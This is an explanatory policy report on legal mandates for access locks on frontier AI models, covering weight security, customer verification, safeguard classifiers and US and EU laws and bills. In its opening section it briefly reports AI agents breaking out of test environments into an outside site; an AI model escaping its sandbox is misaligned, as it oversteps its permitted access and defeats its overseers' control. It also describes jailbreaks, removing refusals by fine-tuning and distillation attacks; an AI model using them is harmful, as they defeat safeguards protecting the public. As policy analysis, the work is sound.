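# Legally required access locks on frontier AI models

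## What an access lock on an AI model is, and who has to make it work

An access lock on an AI model is any technical measure that decides who may copy the model, who may use it, or which requests it will serve. AI companies have always had commercial reasons to install such locks, but the legal duty is newer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules for frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. (Statutes often set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training.) The nine include enacted laws, failed and pending bills, and voluntary commitments. Eight of them call for security measures to keep unauthorised people away from the model.

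A mandate is a legal duty to install, maintain or describe an access lock. Supporters expect it to make serious misuse rarer, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies, however, may have to find out who their customers are and show that their locks hold, and people dispute how much safety this work adds. Locks on users also do not restrain what a model does by itself. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Axios covered the incident in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

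### Weights, and the interface in front of them

A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights, determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, according to a July 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. To set the weights, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model, and an automatic procedure adjusts them to improve the outputs. A frontier model's file runs to terabytes, according to a 2024 report by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, on protecting weights from theft.

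The file costs far less to use than to make. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only two more things, the computing power to run the model and its architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers fit together. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words, in 2024. The architecture is hard to keep secret because so many engineers have to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

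Vendors are companies that develop a model or sell access to it, including cloud providers and resellers. They can keep the weights on machines they control and let customers use the model through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends text to the vendor's servers, where the model runs and sends text back. Chat websites work much the same way, except that a person types the text. The customer doesn't have access to the weights in either case. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight models. NTIA also describes arrangements in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers.

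When something goes wrong, a vendor can close a customer's API account, and the customer's next request fails. The vendor can also cut off every customer at once. After a US government order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, the company disabled both for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

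A developer that has released its model's weights can neither withdraw them nor see what people do with them, as NTIA points out. A download site can delete its copy, but everyone who already has the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one of its models, Mixtral 8x7B, through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it. NTIA was writing about deliberate release, but stolen weights are no easier to recall once they circulate. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Anyone with a copy can also remove the model's built-in refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples.

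Closing an account does not take back the answers the customer already has, and a determined customer may return under another name.

### Locks on the weights, the account and the request

A weight lock controls who can copy the stored file. It includes encryption, strict limits on which staff and programs can read the weights, and alarms on large outgoing transfers. RAND grades such defences from SL1 to SL5, by how capable an attacker they should stop. The file's size helps the defender, because moving terabytes is easy to notice. Most work with a model also does not require free access to the whole file, so engineers can run the weights through an interface that resists copying. But customers expect answers at any hour, so the vendor cannot keep the weights on a machine with no outside connection.

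An account lock controls who may use the model. The weakest kind requires only an email address and a payment card. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a help page current in November 2026, describes a stricter one. For certain products and models, OpenAI may ask a business for its legal name, address and official registration number, or ask an individual for a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. A customer who fails the check keeps their existing access, so the lock restricts only particular models and features.

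A request lock controls what the model will do for somebody who is already in. Part of it sits inside the model, which the developer trains to decline dangerous tasks. Another part sits alongside: a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that scans requests and answers and blocks the ones it rates as dangerous. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the general public in June 2026, into four bands:

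- prohibited, such as building ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw)
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
- benign, such as debugging

Anthropic intends the classifiers to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk bands. The classifiers also block a large share of low-risk requests, because the company would rather turn away some harmless work than let a harmful request through. A jailbreak is an unusual way of asking that gets past the safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

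Some of these failures are much worse than others. A narrow jailbreak gives the user one thing the vendor meant to withhold. A stolen login lets the thief do whatever the customer could, until somebody notices. Stolen weights defeat every lock, because the account checks and classifiers run on the vendor's servers, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals trained into the model.

### One request, from login to answer

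The rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as of early December 2026, are detailed enough that we can trace a single request from start to finish. Suppose a retailer employs a red team, people who attack the company's own systems to find vulnerabilities before criminals do. One of them wants a Claude model to write an exploit for a flaw in the retailer's checkout software.

The account lock applies well before anyone types the request. The retailer must supply its legal name, address and registration number, and the employee who applies must show photo ID. Red Team Access, the tier that covers this work, also requires proof of a working security programme, such as a current security certificate or a paid scheme for outside bug-hunters that has run for at least a year. The retailer must attest that it uses phishing-resistant logins, company-controlled devices and background checks.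 Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is currently slowing reviews. If it approves the application, an administrator at the retailer assigns the access to a workspace. The tier allows 75 users, and if the retailer exceeds that number, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back under the limit.

The tester signs in to a workspace where API keys must be switched off. An API key is a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password, and anyone who copies a working key can use it. Anthropic's servers match the login to the retailer's account, workspace and tier. A colleague outside the approved workspace could still use Claude, but with the ordinary safeguards.

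The next lock, the request lock, would probably block an ordinary customer who asked for an exploit, but the Red Team Access tier permits exploit development. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain off limits to everyone. Anthropic warns that approved users will still have some requests blocked by mistake.

If the request passes, the servers run it through the model's weights and send back text. Because of the weight lock, the tester gets the exploit but not the weights that produced it. Classifiers can also stop a harmful answer before it reaches the tester. Anthropic normally retains the data afterwards to look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw the retailer's access at any time if it sees a breach of its policies.

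The account lock and the request lock are tied together here because a classifier cannot tell from the text of a request who is asking or under what authorisation. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful versions of the work in its high-risk band differ in those two respects, and a criminal can claim to be a red team. The vendor therefore has to either block the work for everyone or find out who is asking. OpenAI has a similar arrangement in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved customers fewer refusals on cybersecurity work. According to OpenAI's instructions, though, even an approved customer's requests to the model GPT-6.1 Terra get the standard safeguards if the customer's software leaves the relevant setting out of its API call.

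Several companies may have to cooperate to make an access lock work. The retailer could reach Claude through Amazon, Google, Microsoft or a smaller platform built on Claude. On Google's Agent Platform, for example, the customer has to link its project to Anthropic's verification system and turn on data sharing with Anthropic. In these cases, a statute that puts the duty on the model's developer would bind a different company from one that puts it on the seller.

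### Two meanings of "verify"

People who argue about access locks use "verify" for two different jobs. User verification means checking who a customer is, where they are, or whether they belong to a permitted group. Lock testing means checking that a lock withstands attack.

Both user verification and lock testing appear in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company says it cut off all its customers in June because it had no reliable way to verify their nationality in real time. It also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US Commerce Department body, tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That verdict comes through Anthropic, which had an interest in publicizing it.

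Doing one job well doesn't help with the other. A vendor could hold a passport scan for every customer but run a classifier that an unskilled user can get past with a few reworded prompts. It could also have an excellent classifier without knowing who its customers are.

The burdens also differ. User verification has to be done for each new customer, by somebody in contact with that customer, and it involves personal documents. The vendor can hire help. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* names an outside firm, Persona Identities, that collects and holds the ID images and selfies. Lock testing takes skilled attackers and has to be redone whenever there is a new model or safeguard. It can be done by the vendor, an auditor, a government or independent researchers, whom Anthropic invites to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

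Much of the dispute over mandates is therefore about which job the law gives to the vendor. An order to keep out foreign nationals requires user verification, while a duty to protect weights from theft requires a lock and, unless the law names an outside tester, leaves the vendor to judge its own work. CSIS finds that California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave outside evaluation of frontier models optional, while Illinois S.B. 315 requires it. Such evaluation covers a model's safety in general, and lock testing is one part of it. A company could reasonably welcome outside testers and still object to collecting passports, so asking whether it is for or against "verification" is not very useful.

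Some verification relies on the word of the company being verified. When the retailer attests that it runs background checks on its red team, for example, Anthropic trusts that it has done them.

### Reducing a risk and shifting it

A $1,000 bicycle with a one-in-ten chance of being stolen in a given year has an expected loss of $100. A better lock that halves the chance of theft lowers the expected loss to $50, which is risk reduction. Theft insurance is a form of risk shifting, because the owner pays a premium and the insurer takes on the $100 expected loss, but theft is just as likely. In general, a harm with probability p and cost L has an expected loss of p × L. Risk reduction lowers p or L, while risk shifting changes only who bears the loss.

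A single measure can do some of each. In June 2026, Anthropic tried to lower p by training a new classifier against one reported jailbreak of Fable 5. By the company's own count, the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also concedes that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, which burdens programmers who have done nothing wrong.

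Compliance work can move down the chain to customers in the same way. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies using the affected models trace every internal tool that might call them, work out which foreign employees could reach them, and keep records of when access stopped. A customer could do all of this perfectly and still have no evidence that a cyberattack had become less likely.

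Shifting the cost of a harm to another party sometimes reduces the harm, but only if that party can do something about it. An insurer that keeps paying for stolen bicycles, for example, will soon insist on better locks. But a retailer that has to list its foreign employees has no say in how well Anthropic's classifiers work.

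## What current and proposed laws require

California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law on frontier models to take effect. It requires large developers to publish a description of their security practices and follow it, but it sets no standard for how hard a model's weights must be to steal. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, all three laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

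The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to have adequate security, regardless of what they publish about it. Export controls bar groups of people or companies from access, usually based on nationality or the country where a company has its headquarters. Several proposals in Congress would give government reviewers access to a model before its public release.

The table is current as of 4 December 2026. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, and the NSA is the National Security Agency.

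| Rule | Status | Whom it binds | What they must lock | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | In force | Frontier developers; the security duty covers those with revenue above $500 million | Unreleased weights, as the developer's own framework describes | The developer; the state Attorney General can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; in force 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Unreleased weights, as the developer's own framework describes | The developer; a state oversight office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
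| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted; accounts of the start date differ (2027 or 2028) | Frontier developers | Unreleased weights, as the developer's own framework describes | An outside evaluator | Unconfirmed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The model and its physical infrastructure, to an adequate level | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
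| AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced; BIS issued a rescission in November 2026 | Exporters of certain closed weights | Weights sent or stored abroad | BIS, through licences | Export-law penalties, never applied |
| Executive Order 14409 | In effect, voluntary | Nobody | Nothing | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | House bill, under revision | Large frontier developers | Nonpublic weights, to federal minimum requirements | A yearly outside auditor; a licensed verifier for the very largest | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
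| American AI Security Act | House bill, in committee | Developers of covered models | Whatever the NSA's recommendations call for | The NSA, before release | Release generally has to wait |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Outline only | Developers of the most advanced models | Models, with safeguards matched to a hazard level | Federal examiners inside the company | No amounts given |

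The two House bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress.

### Describing security: the state laws

S.B. 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each of them must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The seventh of the ten topics the statute lists for the framework is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws. These practices must address insiders as well as outsiders.

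A developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, but the developer also decides how much the framework promises. If a company's framework requires two people to approve every transfer of weights and an engineer moves them alone, the company faces a penalty of up to $1 million. The Attorney General would have a much weaker case over the same conduct if the framework promised only to follow good industry practice. The law does not require developers to reach any particular level on RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. The statute currently names no standard, but these descriptions may become more demanding if standards bodies write specific ones.

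The developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

A disclosure law works largely through embarrassment, because customers, journalists and competitors can read what a company has promised. That pressure is probably weakest on weight security, because S.B. 53 lets a developer redact whatever it must to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, provided it explains the nature of the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. The exception is sensible, since a detailed account of the defences would help a thief, but outsiders may learn little about the lock beyond its existence.

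S.B. 53 also does not define "unreleased." The better reading is that weights stay unreleased until people outside the company can get the file. A company might argue that it released a model's weights when it began selling access to the model through an API. But the statute uses a separate word, "deploy," for making a model available for use, and the legislature could have written "undeployed" if it had wanted the duty to end at launch. On either reading, a developer that publishes its weights has no duty to secure them afterwards.

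In California, unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report to the state, only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model and nobody was hurt, this part of the law would not require the company to report it. Because the duty depends on an injury, a report may come months after the theft. The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

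S.B. 53 is still further from requiring locks on accounts or requests. Nothing in it obliges a vendor to find out who its customers are. The framework has to describe how the developer applies mitigations against catastrophic risk, and a safeguard classifier could be one of them, but the choice is the developer's. The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty again. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, and in which a model does one of the following:

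- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A gang that uses a model to write an exploit but directs the attack itself seems to fall outside all of these provisions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity programmes try to prevent this kind of misuse by checking who the customer is, so the companies' voluntary locks go further than the law on this point.

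New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's S.B. 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under S.B. 53, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois adds the compulsory outside evaluation that CSIS noted, but neither state sets a security level. Published summaries of the Illinois Act disagree about whether its security duties begin in 2027 or 2028, so a developer would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

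California may go further. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If the baseline covered weight security, the state would decide how well developers must protect their models' weights. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor and the legislature will decide whether to act on the recommendations.

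### Requiring adequate security: the EU and the FRONTIER Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer that followed a weak security plan would comply with S.B. 53 but could still break European law.

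The Act does not define what is adequate, so most developers look to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with a chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show compliance, and others have to show that they meet the duty some other way. Under that chapter, each signatory has to state which attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and outsiders without state backing, and choose security measures to match. RAND's scale follows similar reasoning, but under the Code the company picks the level and the AI Office can challenge its choice.

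METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published a sample framework that draws mainly on this chapter (METR, 2025). The framework has separate sections for safety mitigations, security mitigations and whether the mitigations work. In another section, the company estimates when its models will reach higher tiers of risk, so a company that fills it in honestly has to consider the locks it will need later as well as those it needs now.

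The Code exempts signatories from the security commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download. The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and the Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026.

In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as co-author. The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) follows much of the wording of California's S.B. 53 and adds federal requirements. A large frontier developer would have to publish a framework that includes cybersecurity for its "nonpublic" weights, a clearer word than California's "unreleased". A developer counts as large if, over the previous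 three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A well-funded company with few sales could therefore avoid S.B. 53's main duties but still be covered by the federal bill.

The bill differs from S.B. 53 in four ways that matter for access locks:

- A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The official could use this power to set a security level for weights.
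- Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone got hurt. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.
- The definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a "cyber weapon", so it could reach the gang that directs its own attack, if the damage were great enough.
- Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a lapse of 30 days could cost up to $30 million.

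Outside auditors would check each year whether a large developer had kept to its framework. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework itself was good enough.

The bill treats risk mitigation as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has anticipated benefits of $100 billion and a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if a better lock costing a few million dollars could have cut the chance to 1%. A test designed for locks would weigh the cost of each further improvement against the risk it removes. As drafted, the test allows weaker locks on more valuable models, unless the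 Under Secretary's minimum requirements call for stronger ones.

The July text may be replaced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a November Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. None of these reported changes concerns the security of weights.

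### Shutting people out: export law

The US government came closest to directly requiring companies to lock up model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025. The rule dealt mostly with chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which lists goods and technology that may need an export licence. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It excluded published weights and the weights of closed models less capable than the best open-weight model. Companies that wanted to hold controlled weights abroad would have had to meet security conditions.

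BIS announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It issued the formal rescission on 15 November 2026, in an interim rule that mainly concerns foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the international law firm WilmerHale, notes that the interim rule takes effect only on publication in the Federal Register, which had not happened by 18 November. A complete rescission would remove the entry for weights along with the rest of the rule, but an agency can withdraw a rule and keep part of it, so the outcome depends on the interim rule's line-by-line amendments to the Control List. BIS never made a developer secure its weights under the entry.

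Export law can also apply when nothing leaves the country. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. Letting the person inspect the technology can count as a release. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

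If BIS controlled a model's weights in this way, a San Francisco laboratory that employed an Indian engineer on a temporary visa might need the same licence to let her open the weight file as to send the file to India. The laboratory could apply for a licence or rearrange its systems so that she could work with the model without seeing the weights. The deemed-export rule would then act as a weight lock against insiders, but it would restrict them by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will steal, since citizens can also be bribed.

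API use is harder to fit into this scheme because the customer never receives the weights. According to WilmerHale, BIS long advised that providing computing capacity is not an export, since the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. The same reasoning suggests that a foreigner who asks a hosted model a question has not received the model. But the model's answer could itself be an export if it gave a foreign customer detailed instructions for making a controlled item, because those instructions could be controlled technology.

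The November rule departs from BIS's earlier advice, but only for large amounts of computing power on advanced chips. It restricts the supply of chips to data centres that serve companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. WilmerHale reads it as also covering cases where the exporter knows that a data centre serves a permitted customer who may train or provide AI models for a company from one of those countries. A vendor that sold model access to a Chinese company could therefore create a licensing problem for whoever supplied its chips. But the duty would fall on the companies that export or hold the hardware, and the rule does not treat each API call as an export.

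BIS's power to do even this much is doubtful. The bureau had lobbied for a Remote Access Security Act that would have given it authority over cloud access, apparently because it believed it needed a new statute. Congress has not passed that bill, and BIS issued the rule anyway. WilmerHale concludes that the statutory basis for parts of the rule is unclear.

The government's June 2026 order to Anthropic barred foreign nationals from two models, even if they only wanted to type questions. That went further than the old advice on computing capacity would suggest. Export law could support such an order only if using a hosted model counts as receiving technology, or if officials can identify some other power. The Diffusion Rule would not have supported it, because the rule's entry on AI models covered their weights, not their answers.

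### Giving reviewers access before release

Pre-release access is not itself a lock, and it slightly increases the number of people who can reach the model. It can lead to better locks if reviewers find a weakness and can require the developer to fix it.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed in early June 2026, directs agencies to draw up a voluntary framework (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Under it, developers may let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly states that the framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. The accord that Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in September is also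 voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as relying largely on internal and external auditors.

The American AI Security Act would make review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

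The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk's account suggests that the bill does not prescribe particular locks, so the NSA could ask one company for a stronger classifier and another for tighter control of its weights. This would fit the lock to the model, but a developer could not know what it had to build until the review was nearly over. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

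Senate negotiators have been working on a broader bill. A September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. It could require a good lock without mentioning locks, because a court would ask what a sensible company would have done.

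According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft bill, which would limit government action against an advanced model to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The article gives few details, and the full bill may give regulators more power than it suggests. Critics of the bill object to letting technology firms decide how many deaths are acceptable. The "50 people" in the headline probably refers to the casualty threshold that S.B. 53 and the FRONTIER Act already use. For access locks, the most important limit is that a risk must be imminent, because a weakly guarded weight file is a constant danger but officials could seldom prove that a theft was about to happen.

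Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a wider outline on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main elements, which include:

- compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent safety tests, with government power to block a model
- outside evaluators with access much like an employee's
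- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further

Amodei's outline would let the government step in well before an emergency, which is hard to reconcile with the October account of Anthropic's bill. Either the company's position changed within six weeks or the two documents cover different powers.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an outline published in November, contains the most direct proposal to match access locks to how dangerous a model is. It borrows from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and from biosafety levels, under which laboratories that handle deadlier germs need stronger containment. Standards officials, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, and would publish the levels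 within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities, and test whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse.

The outline does not name its author. Lau and colleagues report that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer also released an outline in November, but that does not establish that this document is theirs. The outline does not specify hazard levels, a computing threshold or penalty amounts, and the civil liability it describes appears under the heading of defence AI. One weakness of its comparison with biosafety is that a laboratory knows which germ it is storing, while a model's dangerous abilities may be discovered only after months of use. Examiners would therefore have to assign the hazard level before they had the best evidence for it.

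No federal mandate has passed since 1 December. Congress spent the week questioning Nvidia's chief executive about chips and China, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January (AP, 4 December). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds support in both parties for compulsory frameworks but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, since a Republican president can veto it. Senator Bernie Sanders plans to reintroduce a permanent ban on superintelligence in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Such a ban would prohibit anyone from building the systems it covered, rather than regulate who may have access to them.

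### Disputes over legal authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes export-control orders harder for companies to challenge in court. It exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that people normally use to challenge a federal agency's actions as arbitrary. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution. This is partly why the scope of the words "export" and "technology" matters. If API access is neither, the agency has no power to regulate it, and the exemption may not protect the order.

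The main constitutional argument rests on the First Amendment's protection of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another appeals court agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) that code can be speech, but it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

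Weights are a harder case than either of these. Nobody can read a terabyte of numbers for ideas the way a programmer reads source code. But researchers publish weights for others to study, and a model's answers are text. A court that followed *Corley* could accept that weights have some expressive value and still allow the government to control them because of what they do.

The argument is weak against a law that requires developers to secure weights they have chosen to keep secret, because they lose no chance to speak. It is much stronger against a law that forbids developers to publish weights they want to release. Compulsory review before release falls somewhere in between. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film-censorship board to decide quickly and to give film-makers a prompt route to a judge. The American AI Security Act sets deadlines and lets a developer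 proceed if the government misses them, which would help defend the Act against a similar challenge.

Orders that shut out foreigners also raise a First Amendment problem. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but foreigners living in the United States do under *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945). The government would therefore find it easier to defend a ban on customers in Beijing than a ban on a Chinese student in Boston, although deemed-export rules have treated the two alike for decades.

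Even a law that requires only a description can raise First Amendment problems, because it compels a company to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. S.B. 53 is probably safer, because a company's account of how it protects a file is closer to an ordinary safety disclosure than to an opinion on a political controversy.

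Congress can override the state laws, and S.B. 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state statute by order. The Senate's September draft would have overridden state AI laws, whereas Trahan's rewrite would leave stricter ones in force. Under a bill like hers, a developer might have to meet a federal minimum for its weights and a higher one in California.

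## Four views on whether the law should require locks

By 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ over who should test the models and how much the government should prescribe.

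People outside Congress disagree more deeply. Some want the law to require access locks. Others think mandates mostly shift risk onto vendors and their customers. A third group wants the law to set a result, such as weights that a skilled thief cannot copy, and let the developer choose the lock. Advocates of open weights object to the locks themselves and would rather see capable models published.

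### Require the locks

If criminals stole a frontier model and used it to shut down a chain of hospitals, the developer would lose a trade secret and perhaps some customers. The hospitals and their patients would lose far more, even though they had no say in how well the developer guarded the model. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on its locks.

Competition makes the problem worse. A company that delays a launch by two months to tighten its security gives its rivals two months to win customers, and customers can't easily tell a well-guarded model from a badly guarded one. If the law imposes the same duty on every large developer, none of them falls behind by complying.

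A court could make the developer pay damages after a theft, but nobody could get the model back. Amodei has made the same point about weights that developers publish deliberately, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Supporters of mandates see this as a reason to require the lock before the first copy gets out.

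Anthropic is the most prominent developer to ask for such a law. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would require large developers to maintain a security programme for the whole environment in which they build and run their models. The programme would have to withstand insiders and outsiders, and its required strength would depend on how much damage a breach could do. The duty would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

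These developers would regularly attack their own defences and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. They would also have to report any theft of weights within 15 days, even if nobody had been hurt. Outside evaluators who received a model with its safeguards removed would need strong security too, since thieves could otherwise steal it from them.

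The framework also calls on developers to watch for distillation attacks, in which an outsider sends a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The copy is imperfect, but it gives the attacker some of the original's abilities without access to its weights. A weight lock does not prevent this, so developers also have to watch how customers use the API.

The enforcement section is weaker on security than the rest of the framework. It recommends civil penalties for developers that skip evaluations, fail to publish a safety framework or fail to report incidents, but it does not list poor security among these offences. As written, the penalty for failing to guard the weights is less clear than the penalty for failing to report their theft.

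Amodei argues that the government should regulate frontier models as it already regulates cars, aircraft and drugs. He wants it to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic supported the state laws that require companies to describe their safety practices, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says transparency alone is no longer enough. The company points to Claude Mythos Preview, which it says found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

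In Congress, Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace compulsory review. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Officials could then make a particular lock a condition of the licence.

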